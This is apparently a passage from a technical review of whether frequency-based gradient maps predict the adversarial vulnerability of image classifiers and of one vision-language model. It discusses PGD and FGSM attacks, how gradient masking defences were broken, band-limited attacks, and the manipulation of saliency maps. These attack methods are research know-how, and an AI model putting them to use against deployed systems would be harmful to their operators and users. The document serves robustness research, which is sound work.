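A map of the attack gradient predicts how fast the loss will rise over a very small step. But an attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong answer at any point within the budget, and that point may be far from the original image. The map can therefore overstate or understate how vulnerable the model is. The loss may rise along a bright frequency but soon level off, and the map can be completely black for an image on which the model is easily fooled.

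### From a slope to a wrong answer

After a step of length t in a fixed direction, the loss has changed by approximately

at + ½bt²

The map shows the slope a but not the curvature b, which is the rate at which the slope changes along the way.

Suppose the loss has a slope of 4 and a curvature of −4 along one wave, and a slope of 1 and a curvature of 4 along another. The first wave has 16 times the power of the second on a gradient spectrum. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.38 along the first wave and 0.12 along the second, which matches the map's ranking. A step of 1 raises it by 2 along the first and 3 along the second. The order reverses at a step length of 0.75.

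PGD accounts for curvature by computing a new gradient after each step, so a map drawn at the original image may not show where the attack ends up. Running the model once more, on the altered image, tests the map's prediction. If the map predicts that a signed step of one brightness level will raise the loss by 0.59, an actual rise of 0.55 means the map is a good guide at that step size, while a rise of 0.05 means it is not.

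A perturbation can raise the loss without making the model's answer wrong. With two classes, the predicted label changes when the loss passes 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Raising the loss from 0.1 to 0.6 leaves the label unchanged, while a smaller rise from 0.6 to 0.8 changes it. An image with a steeper gradient is therefore not always easier to attack.

Very confident predictions cause a different problem because they shrink the loss gradient. With two classes and a margin of m, the size of the loss gradient is the size of the margin's gradient divided by 1 + eᵐ. This multiplies the margin's gradient by 0.12 at a margin of 2 and by 0.000045 at a margin of 10. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so a tiny gradient does not hinder it until rounding affects the calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic, a margin above about 17 makes the correct class's probability round to exactly 1. The correct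 class's logit then drops out of the gradient, and the map shows only the gradient of the rival's logit. At a margin of about 104, the rival's weight also rounds to zero and the map turns black, although a map of the margin's gradient at the same image would look normal.

### Gradients that only look safe

Some defences have relied on this effect, usually unintentionally. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, divides the logits by a large number during training but not afterwards, so the finished network has very large logits.

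Multiplying every logit by 10 changes no prediction on any image, so the same adversarial examples exist. But for the cat picture from earlier, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the cat's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.99995, and the weight on the dog-minus-cat gradient falls from 0.24 to 0.000045. That gradient is also ten times larger, so its contribution to the map shrinks by a factor of about 540. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked distilled networks through the logits instead and succeeded practically every time.

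The best-known study of gradient masking is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They examined nine defences from a single conference that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven seemed strong because their gradients were useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking.

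They described three causes, each of which spoils a gradient map. **Shattered gradients** come from operations such as rounding. If a defence rounds pixel values to multiples of 0.1, the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the map is black. Yet raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so the defence makes the change five times larger. **Stochastic gradients** come from random steps, such as resizing the picture by a random amount, so each random draw gives a different map. **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation, in which the derivatives shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

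The same paper lists signs that a model's gradients may be unreliable:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a repeated one | The repeated attack should be at least as strong |
| An attack made on another model beats one that uses the model's own gradients | The second attacker has more information |
| Some images survive an attack with no budget | Without a limit, the attacker can replace the whole picture |
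| Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none | Following a sound gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every smaller perturbation is still allowed |

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, builds some of these checks into a standard test. One of its attacks uses a loss that stays the same when all the logits grow by the same factor, which handles the cat example above. Another uses no gradients at all. Passing such a test still doesn't prove that a defence works. Also in 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by designing an attack for each one. A dark map from an untested defence is therefore hardly evidence that attacks will fail.

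### Do attacks use the frequencies that the map marks?

For models without masking, some evidence suggests that the frequency maps predict attacks. Krishnamachari and colleagues plotted the gradient spectra of several models beside the spectra of L2 PGD perturbations with a budget of 3, and the curves matched closely. They point out that this is expected, since PGD builds its perturbations from input gradients.

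The match is almost guaranteed by definition, but not entirely, because PGD computes a new gradient at each step. It shows that the gradients along the path keep roughly the same mix of frequencies, which curvature could have changed. The match doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, or whether a different kind of attack would have used other frequencies.

A second experiment in the same paper is a more independent test, because it changed the images without using any gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained some models to concentrate their gradients in a chosen part of the spectrum, then added single waves to the test images. The gradient spectrum predicted which waves affected these models most. Models with low-frequency gradients were most sensitive to low-frequency waves, and those with middle-frequency gradients were most sensitive to middle-frequency waves.

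Maiya and colleagues came closest to testing whether the maps predict attack success. They ran band-limited attacks on each of the 64 block frequencies. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did the most damage to the standard model, while low-frequency attacks did the most damage to the adversarially trained one, which fits the gradient maps. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy across the spectrum but didn't change the overall trend from low to high frequencies, which also fits the maps.

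These attacks follow the part of the gradient in the chosen band, so they are not independent of the map either. But the measured accuracy could still have contradicted the map if the loss had levelled off quickly in the bright bands.

Because the attacks take the sign of the gradient, a low-frequency attack on the standard CIFAR-10 model would also have spilled into the high frequencies, where the model was weakest. Maiya and colleagues still found a clear difference between bands, even though this spillover should have narrowed it by making the low frequencies look more vulnerable than they were.

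They then repeated the test on broader bands with a frequency-limited version of AutoAttack and saw the same trends. They used slightly smaller budgets for the standard CIFAR-10 model in this test, so its accuracies are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

Both papers present the agreement in plots, which show its direction but not its strength. The first-order theory would allow a sharper test, because it predicts that an L2 attack confined to one band will raise the loss by

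ε × √(gradient power in that band)

Plotting this prediction against the measured rise in each frequency band, at several perturbation budgets, would show how large a perturbation can get before the map no longer predicts the rise accurately.

### Is a dark band a safe band?

Because of the square root in that formula, dark bands are more dangerous than they look. A band with 1% of the gradient's power would look black on a linear brightness scale, but an attacker confined to it needs a perturbation only about ten times as long for the same first-order gain. If the unrestricted attack needs to change a typical pixel by 0.3 brightness levels, the restricted one needs 3, which is still below the usual ImageNet limit of 4.

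An attacker cannot exploit a frequency band that never reaches the model. If a fixed linear filter removes every wave above some cutoff before the image enters the network, the gradient above the cutoff is exactly zero, and no perturbation made only of those waves can change the output, whatever its size. The attacker can still use everything below the cutoff. A softer filter, which only weakens the high frequencies, also weakens the gradient there, but the attacker can compensate with a larger perturbation. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a low-pass layer in front of a network improved its robustness. They warn that such a layer also changes the gradients that attacks use, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model's use of frequencies.

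#### Low-frequency attacks on adversarially trained models

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked the leading defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet-style photographs. They found that the defences mostly protected against high-frequency perturbations, and that adversarially trained models were roughly as vulnerable as undefended models to low-frequency ones.

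Krishnamachari and colleagues read this result as support for the maps, because adversarially trained ImageNet models have gradients concentrated at low frequencies. They also cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks do not easily fool standard ImageNet models, whose gradients peak at middle and high frequencies. This finding is hard to reconcile with the statement that the two kinds of model are about equally vulnerable, unless the two findings come from different settings.

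If the two kinds of model are about equally vulnerable, a map of shares is a poor guide. In the earlier example, adversarial training raised the low band's share of the gradient's power from 10% to 60%, although the power itself fell from 10 to 6 there and from 90 to 4 at high frequencies. For an L2 attack of length 1, the first-order gains are:

| Attack | Standard model | Adversarially trained model | Reduction |
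|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 10.0 | 3.2 | 68% |
| Low frequencies only | 3.2 | 2.4 | 23% |

Adversarial training made the full attack much weaker but had little effect on the low-frequency one. The low band looks dark in the standard model's map only because the high band is so much brighter.

The competition allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can see low-frequency perturbations of that size. Maiya and colleagues limited changes to 4 levels on ImageNet and report that low-frequency perturbations were imperceptible at that limit.

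#### Why JPEG compression failed

JPEG compression removes fine detail by rounding each block's DCT coefficients, and it rounds the high frequencies most coarsely. With the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the coefficient for the slowest horizontal wave is rounded to a multiple of 11, and the coefficient for the finest diagonal wave is rounded to a multiple of 99.

If each pixel can move by 4 brightness levels, an attacker can change the slow wave's coefficient by up to 29 and the fine wave's by up to 26. If both coefficients start at zero, rounding erases the fine wave, because 26 is less than half the rounding step of 99. But rounding also raises the slow wave's coefficient from 29 to 33, which slightly strengthens that part of the attack.

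JPEG therefore does stop some perturbations, particularly those computed without allowing for the compression. Yin and colleagues expected it to fail against an attacker who moved to low frequencies, but they did not attack a model protected by JPEG. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that combined several image transformations, including JPEG. Rounding in JPEG gives zero derivatives, so the gradient map of a protected model is black unless a smoother function replaces the rounding. With such a replacement, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest version of the defence to zero.

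JPEG compression also reduces accuracy when there is no attacker. In the corruption tests of Yin and colleagues, compression at five strengths lowered a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 96% to 80% on average, and a standard ImageNet model's from 76% to 66%.

#### Attacks on a vision-language model

The experiments so far used image classifiers. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that answers written questions about pictures, in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. They used 400 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark and ran PGD with a limit of 8 brightness levels. They filtered the perturbation after each signed step, which confines it to its frequency band better than filtering the gradient before the step.

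| Frequencies allowed | Attack success rate | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The difference between the low and high bands is 13 questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. Neither band was safe.

The success rates seem to cover all 400 questions, not just those the model had answered correctly, because each rate corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 400. "Success" probably means that the answer was wrong after the attack. The model answers only about 62% of unaltered SEED-Bench questions correctly, or roughly 247 out of 400, so an attack could hardly have turned 316 right answers into wrong ones. If so, the baseline is the 38% or so of answers that were wrong before the attack, not zero. The last column counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

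Even without an attack, random noise changed about half the model's answers, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or both. Shifting the picture changed only 6% of answers, and rotating it changed 12%. Some of the attacks' effect may therefore come from the model's general sensitivity to noise in this test. Wani and colleagues did not measure gradient spectra, so their comparison of attacks cannot show that either band was dark in the gradient map. It does count against assuming that a model of this kind is safe at high frequencies because it mainly uses broad shapes, which was one of the two hypotheses they tested.

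### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

According to the wider frequency account, a model's sensitivity to each frequency determines how well it classifies images with a given kind of damage. This account works fairly well for fine-grained damage. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on images with Gaussian noise, which made it less sensitive to high frequencies, its accuracy on images with impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) rose from 54% to 83%.

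They then tried the same idea at low frequencies. They measured how strongly fog changes each wave in an average picture, generated random noise with the same strength at each wave, and trained a model on pictures with this "fog noise". If the spectrum were what mattered, the model should have coped better with fog. Its accuracy fell at every level of severity:

| Fog severity | Standard model | Trained on fog noise |
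|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

After the training, the Fourier heat map showed more robustness to low-frequency waves. Fog has most of its power at those frequencies, but accuracy on fog got worse.

Averaged over the five severities of fog, the standard model scored 90%, the fog-noise model 75%, the adversarially trained model 73%, and the model trained on Gaussian noise 72%. The last two had become less robust at the lowest frequencies, which was supposed to explain why they did badly on fog. Yet the fog-noise model, which had become more robust at those frequencies, did nearly as badly.

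Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are different because natural images have most of their power there. A model can learn to ignore fine detail and still recognise most objects, but it loses much of what it needs if it learns to ignore broad shapes. Another possible reason is that a power spectrum leaves out the positions of the waves' crests. Fog forms smooth, connected patches and makes the whole picture paler, while random noise with the same spectrum does neither.

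Maiya and colleagues later described this experiment as showing that training on low-frequency perturbations does not make a model robust to them. They reported the opposite for adversarial training, where models trained on attacks at a given frequency resisted attacks at that frequency. But Yin's fog-noise model did become more robust to low-frequency waves, even though its accuracy on actual fog did not improve. The two papers therefore agree more than Maiya and colleagues suggest.

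### Do robust networks owe their robustness to frequency?

Training a network to imitate activity in the human visual cortex can make it more robust. Such networks also respond more to low frequencies, and some researchers have proposed that this shift explains the robustness. Another proposal focuses on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, because people rely heavily on it to recognise objects. In May 2026, Shao and colleagues tested both ideas.

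They started with eleven ResNet-18 networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes. Seven had learned to match brain scans from seven successive regions of the visual cortex, and four were controls, including an ordinary network and one matched to random signals. Robustness meant accuracy under L-infinity PGD, combined over a range of budgets. Shao and colleagues computed each network's perturbation spectrum and compared changes in each band's share of power with gains in robustness over the ordinary network. The clearest rank correlations were:

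| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 | Below 0.001 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that the share of power between 28 and 56 cycles ranked the networks almost perfectly by robustness. But the four correlations are not independent, because the shares of all the bands add up to 100%. When the share above 56 cycles falls, the combined share of the other bands must rise. The result for 7 to 14 cycles is also weak, because Shao and colleagues tested six bands, and one of six tests could easily give a p-value of 0.033 by chance.

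To test whether the shift causes the robustness, they trained new networks to favour particular bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the waves outside the chosen band but left every wave's strength unchanged. The network could then learn shapes in those images only from the chosen band. They trained five networks for each setting and confirmed from the perturbation spectra that the chosen band's share had risen.

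Favouring the band from 28 to 56 cycles made the networks less robust, and favouring it more strongly made them even less so. Favouring that band together with the frequencies below 3.5 cycles brought the networks' spectra closest to those of the brain-guided ones, but also left them less robust than ordinary networks. Ranking these networks by the share that had worked so well for the first group would have put them in the wrong order.

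The low-frequency result is less clear. Shao and colleagues report that favouring low frequencies made networks as robust as an ordinary network or slightly more so, but in their methods section they describe all the frequency-biased networks as equally or less robust. Either way, the effect was small given how far these networks' spectra shifted. The brain-guided networks gained more robustness even though their spectra shifted much less.

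They also ran the experiment in reverse, scrambling only the chosen band. Scrambling the supposedly crucial band, from 28 to 56 cycles, lowered robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles lowered it more.

The main result is unlikely to reflect a general harm from training on scrambled images, because the networks that favoured low frequencies were trained on equally odd images and were not harmed in the same way. A more serious limit is that Shao and colleagues changed the networks' training images, not their architecture. They note that cells in the visual cortex may get their frequency preferences from fixed wiring, and that a network with such preferences built in might behave differently.

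## Do the maps explain why a model is vulnerable?

Shao and colleagues found a frequency band whose share of the power ranked networks almost perfectly by robustness, yet training new networks to favour that band made them less robust. So a map can go along with vulnerability without explaining it. Researchers use the same maps to support four different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence:

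| Claim about a pixel or wave | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to it | A small change to it moves the output |
| The prediction relies on it | Removing it changes the prediction |
| The data, the training or the design caused the sensitivity | Changing that one factor changes the sensitivity |
| A particular computation in the network carries the sensitivity | Disabling that computation removes the sensitivity |

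An attack gradient is direct evidence for sensitivity alone.

### Sensitive to one wave, reliant on another

In a linear model, sensitivity and reliance can come apart completely. Take the model with the gradient (3, −1, 3, −1) from earlier, which computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄, and give it the uniform grey row (5, 5, 5, 5). The score is 15 − 5 + 15 − 5 = 20. In unitary DFT coefficients, the same calculation is:

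| Frequency | Coefficient of the input | Sensitivity of the score | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The whole score comes from the constant level, so removing that level brings the score to zero. Removing the highest frequency changes nothing because the input contains none of it. Yet the score is twice as sensitive to the highest frequency as to the constant level. An attacker can bring the score to zero by adding an alternating wave that changes each pixel by 2.5, but would have to lower every pixel by 5, turning the row black, to do the same by changing only the constant level.

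A gradient spectrum of this model peaks at the highest frequency. The peak shows that the model is vulnerable to fine patterns, but the model does not use those patterns to recognise this input.

### Removing one frequency at a time

To measure reliance, one can delete a wave and run the model again. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, define an "occluded frequency" score in this way:

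score for frequency i = f(x) − f(x with frequency i removed)

Here f is the logit of the class in question. They use the DCT and remove all components of the same frequency together. They chose deletion over gradients because gradient-based explanations can contradict each other after tiny changes to the image, and they found deletion scores more consistent.

Wang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10. The lowest frequency mattered most in all four. The standard model also had high scores at middle and high frequencies, where the adversarially trained models scored close to zero. They conclude that models are vulnerable because they rely on high-frequency features, and that adversarial training helps by tying the labels to low frequencies.

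Maiya and colleagues repeated the measurement on three datasets, using the absolute change in the logit. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the scores of standard models were already skewed towards low frequencies, and adversarial training changed them across the whole spectrum. They therefore call it incorrect to conclude that adversarial training shifts reliance from high to low frequencies. It would be fairer to say that this conclusion holds for CIFAR-10 but doesn't generalise. The causal conclusion is harder to defend. Standard ImageNet models are easy to fool even though they rely mostly on low frequencies, so reliance on fine detail can't be the general reason for vulnerability.

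Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that attackers should prefer high frequencies, but their proof doesn't favor any frequency. They prove that the sum of the absolute pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient, and infer that low-frequency attacks must distort the image more. The same bound holds at every frequency, because the change in any DFT coefficient is a sum of pixel changes multiplied by numbers of size 1. In a row of four pixels, for example, raising each by 0.1 and moving them alternately up and down by 0.1 both give a total absolute change of 0.4 and change only one coefficient, by 0.4.

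Their measurement of attacks favours high frequencies for another reason. It divides the change in each DCT coefficient by the photograph's own coefficient, which is usually small at high frequencies, so a change of the same size looks larger there.

Occlusion scores, by contrast, favor low frequencies. In a linear model, the score for a wave is the model's sensitivity to that wave times the wave's strength in the picture. A model equally sensitive to all waves would therefore get its highest scores at low frequencies, where photographs have their strongest waves. Part of the low-frequency skew on ImageNet may come from this general property of photographs rather than from the model.

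Deleting one frequency at a time can also completely miss a model's reliance on those frequencies. Suppose a model's score equals the larger of two wave strengths, and both are 1. Deleting either wave leaves the score at 1, so both appear useless, but deleting both lowers the score to 0.

### Learned Fourier masks

A mask over all the frequencies at once can find such combinations. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (Karantzas, Besier and colleagues, 2022), a layer in front of a trained network multiplies each DFT coefficient of the image by an adjustable weight and transforms the result back into pixels. The network's own weights stay fixed. The search for the mask M minimises

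exp([loss on the masked image − loss on the original]²) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights in M)

where the first part is summed over the images. The first part keeps the network's performance unchanged, and the second pushes as many weights as possible to zero. What remains is a small set of waves that is sufficient for the network.

Karantzas and colleagues used VGG11 networks and 6,644 greyscale ImageNet pictures in five classes. When each network had one mask for the whole validation set, the adversarially trained network's mask had more weight at low frequencies than the standard network's. The change varied by direction, which a curve of ring totals would hide. Training on images of varying scale also moved the mask towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images moved it towards high ones.

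They then learned a separate mask for each picture. These masks kept very few waves, and the filtered pictures looked like textures that nobody could recognise, although the network still classified them correctly. When they instead kept only the waves that the masks had dropped, people could recognise the pictures, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%.

The masks were learned only for pictures that the network had classified correctly, so more than half of the pictures kept their label without any of the supposedly essential waves in their masks. Those waves were sufficient for the network to assign the label, but in most cases not necessary.

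The search may also create the evidence it finds. It adjusts a large number of weights for a single picture, with the correct label as part of the objective, on a network that small, well-chosen changes can easily steer. A mask could therefore work as an adversarial perturbation towards the correct class. This would explain why the filtered pictures are unrecognisable, why a simple linear classifier could tell a picture's class from its mask, and why masks learned on clean pictures restored the network's accuracy on attacked versions of them. One could test this by learning masks for a wrong label. If equally sparse masks succeeded, the masks would be weak evidence of what the original prediction relied on. The mask for a whole dataset is less prone to this problem, since the same weights have to work for nearly 2,000 pictures.

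### Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

A map meant to explain a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

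Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed a bird after several blocks of an Inception-v3 network had been randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the maps before and after stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the picture, so the bird in the maps came largely from the picture.

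The best reply is that the test's outcome depends on the images used, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows. It combines several objects in one image and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), as its title indicates, also disputes the order of randomisation. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still keep what they learned, so some similarity between the maps is legitimate.

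Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to VGG16 as one of several diagnostics and cites its shortcomings. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies it to a model that detects crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. The correlation between SmoothGrad maps and the original maps was 0.75 after the classifier was randomised, 0.81 after the next block was randomised too, and 0.32 after deeper randomisation. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the map. Kasmi and colleagues report that the correlation for their wavelet maps falls steadily on a ResNet-18.

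*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, which also holds here. A plain gradient passes them almost by definition, since in a linear model the gradient consists of the weights, but passing doesn't show whether an attack will work.

The result for pixel maps also doesn't carry over to frequency maps. Two noisy gradients can be uncorrelated pixel by pixel and still have the same spectrum. Muzellec and colleagues found similar jumps in fine detail in a trained and an untrained ResNet-50, so a frequency map could fail a test that the corresponding pixel map passes. Testing a frequency map would require comparing the trained network's spectrum with that of an untrained network of the same design.

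### Bright pixels in an empty block

A map can depend on the model's weights and still mark the wrong pixels as the reason for a prediction. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction.

Their measure, DiffROAR, ranks each image's pixel values by the size of the gradient. It keeps the top k per cent in one copy of the dataset and the bottom k per cent in another, and sets all other values to zero. It then trains a new network on each copy and subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive result means that the pixels with larger gradients carry more information about the label.

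For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the darkest pixels were better for learning the labels than the brightest. For simpler, fully connected networks, the assumption held on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST the gradient did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. Results for adversarially trained networks were always positive, and more so with larger training budgets. The findings also held for gradients of the loss, so they apply to attack gradients.

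DiffROAR doesn't quite measure what the original network relied on, because it trains a new one. The new network could also learn from the shape of the mask, which differs from image to image. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the label is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy and hardly ever changed their prediction when the pattern was blanked out, so they relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

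When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of standard networks also marked only the top block. Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for the effect in which the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their digit. They prove it for a simplified task and a very wide network with one hidden layer, where training can reach a solution whose loss gradient is equally large at every position where a signal could appear and zero where one never does.

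This is a convincing objection to treating gradients as a measure of what a model relies on, but the gradient is still a correct map of where the model is vulnerable. In a version of the simplified task with ten numbers, one of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A model that adds up the first five classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. If the label is +1, an attacker can bring the score from 1 to 0 by lowering each of the five numbers by 0.2. Four fifths of that reduction comes from positions that held zero.

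A model could instead ignore every value smaller than 0.4 in size. Changes of 0.35 would then have no effect at the empty positions and would leave 0.65 of the signal, so the prediction would not change. The gradient of this model is nonzero only where the signal is. Shah and colleagues saw such maps in networks they had trained against changes of up to 0.35, but they leave open how adversarial training suppresses the leakage. In this example at least, ignoring small values at the empty positions makes both the map cleaner and the model more robust.

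### Changing the map while the predictions stay the same

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) identify a more basic problem in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇h to every logit's gradient. One can therefore make a logit map show anything by choosing h. For example, if h is five times the brightness of a corner pixel, the cat-logit map gains a bright spot in that corner, while the probabilities of cat, dog and fox for the earlier picture stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

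∇h cancels in a margin gradient, and the cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of margin gradients, so neither margin gradients nor attack gradients have this problem. It does affect the gradient of the largest logit, which Maiya and colleagues mapped, and occlusion scores that measure a single logit, including those of Wang and colleagues. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy when testing a map by removing pixels.

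They also describe a way to change loss gradients while barely changing the loss. Suppose the ripple 0.001 × sin(10,000x) is added to the loss, where x is one pixel's value. The loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 10. The map would show this pixel as extremely sensitive, which is correct for an infinitesimal step. But the ripple repeats every 0.16 brightness levels, and an attacker can use it to raise the loss by at most 0.002. The map is bright here without any matching vulnerability, the reverse of the usual case of gradient masking. Measuring how much the loss actually rises after a step of realistic size exposes both cases.

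In practice, nobody adds an arbitrary function to the logits, and real logit gradients do have structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this structure reflects what the network has implicitly learned about how images of a class look. When they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 to strengthen or weaken this implicit model of the images, the gradients became correspondingly more or less readable. In one test, they replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured a standard network's accuracy. The network stayed more accurate when the map came from either of two other networks, one trained to model the images better and one trained with a gradient penalty, than when it came from its own gradients. A map can therefore score well on this test by describing the image, even if it comes from a different model.

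#### Deliberate manipulation

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the weights of trained networks to make their maps misleading while keeping the networks accurate. In one experiment, they first made a network more robust by adversarial training, then moved the region that Grad-CAM highlights while continuing that training. Accuracy on both clean and attacked images stayed at its level from before the manipulation. The location of the highlighted region therefore did not indicate how robust this network was.

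Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, kept the model fixed and added a barely visible perturbation to the image. This made the map match an arbitrary target, while all the class probabilities stayed approximately the same. They also proved a limit on how much the map can change, which grows with the curvature of the network's output and the distance between the two images. For example, if a slope of 4 can change by 40 per unit of distance, moving the image by 0.1 can bring the slope to zero.

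*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a theorem that explains why altered models can keep their predictions. Photographs lie on a surface called the data manifold. A model whose outputs are fixed on this surface can still have any derivatives at right angles to it, so two models can agree on every photograph and have very different gradients.

These results are a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a photograph got its label. The theorem has a different meaning for attack gradients, because an attacker doesn't have to stay on the surface of plausible photographs. Changing the derivatives that lead off that surface changes the model's vulnerability, at least to small steps, so two models with the same predictions on photographs but different attack gradients are open to different attacks. The result of Dombrowski and colleagues does limit what attack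 maps can show, because a gradient that a barely visible change can rearrange describes only a very small neighbourhood of the image.

### Training a model towards a chosen spectrum

None of these tests shows that a model's frequency sensitivity causes anything. For that, someone has to change the sensitivity and see what else changes. Krishnamachari and colleagues did so by adding a penalty on the share of gradient power outside a chosen band. The low-frequency version penalises everything above a sixth of the image's width in cycles, or about 5 cycles on CIFAR-10. They then removed the higher frequencies from the test pictures:

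| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | All frequencies | Up to 7 cycles | Up to 5 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Trained towards low frequencies | 87.1% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Trained towards middle frequencies | 90.6% | 71.5% | 46.2% |
| Trained towards high frequencies | 93.5% | 34.5% | 25.1% |
| Trained towards all bands equally | 87.9% | 69.3% | 45.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 81.6% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
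| Trained on Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 32.4% | 19.5% |

The model trained towards low frequencies lost only 9 percentage points of accuracy on pictures with everything above 5 cycles removed, while the standard model lost 76. The penalty acted on the gradient, but the test removed parts of the picture, so changing what the model was sensitive to also changed what it relied on. Adding a penalty can't explain this by itself, because the same kind of penalty aimed at high frequencies made little difference.

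The link is loose, though. Training towards middle frequencies penalised sensitivity to low ones, yet the resulting model still correctly classified 46% of the pictures from low frequencies alone, far more than the standard model did.

On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, the link does not hold for adversarial training. Adversarially trained ImageNet models have gradients concentrated at low frequencies, yet with everything above 20 cycles removed, the adversarially trained model scored 54.3%, about the same as the standard model's 54.2%. The model trained with a penalty that moves its gradients towards low frequencies scored 67.8%. In moderate fog, a model with a stronger version of this penalty scored 46.7%, the standard model 44.6%, and the adversarially trained model 13.7%. Fog is a mostly low-frequency corruption, and the two ways of moving gradients towards low frequencies had opposite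 effects on it, so the shape of the gradient spectrum can't by itself determine how well a model handles corruption.

Krishnamachari and colleagues show that PGD perturbations follow the imposed spectrum, but their main comparisons don't include accuracy under attack, so the question of adversarial robustness remains open. The penalty controls how gradient power is divided among frequencies but not the total power, so an attack could move to other frequencies and work just as well. Answering the question would require measuring the size of the gradients and the accuracy under attack at several perturbation budgets.

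Maiya and colleagues came closer to testing robustness directly, by choosing which frequencies to attack during adversarial training. Each training perturbation was a weighted sum of two sign steps:

λ × (step from the low-frequency gradient) + (1 − λ) × (step from the high-frequency gradient)

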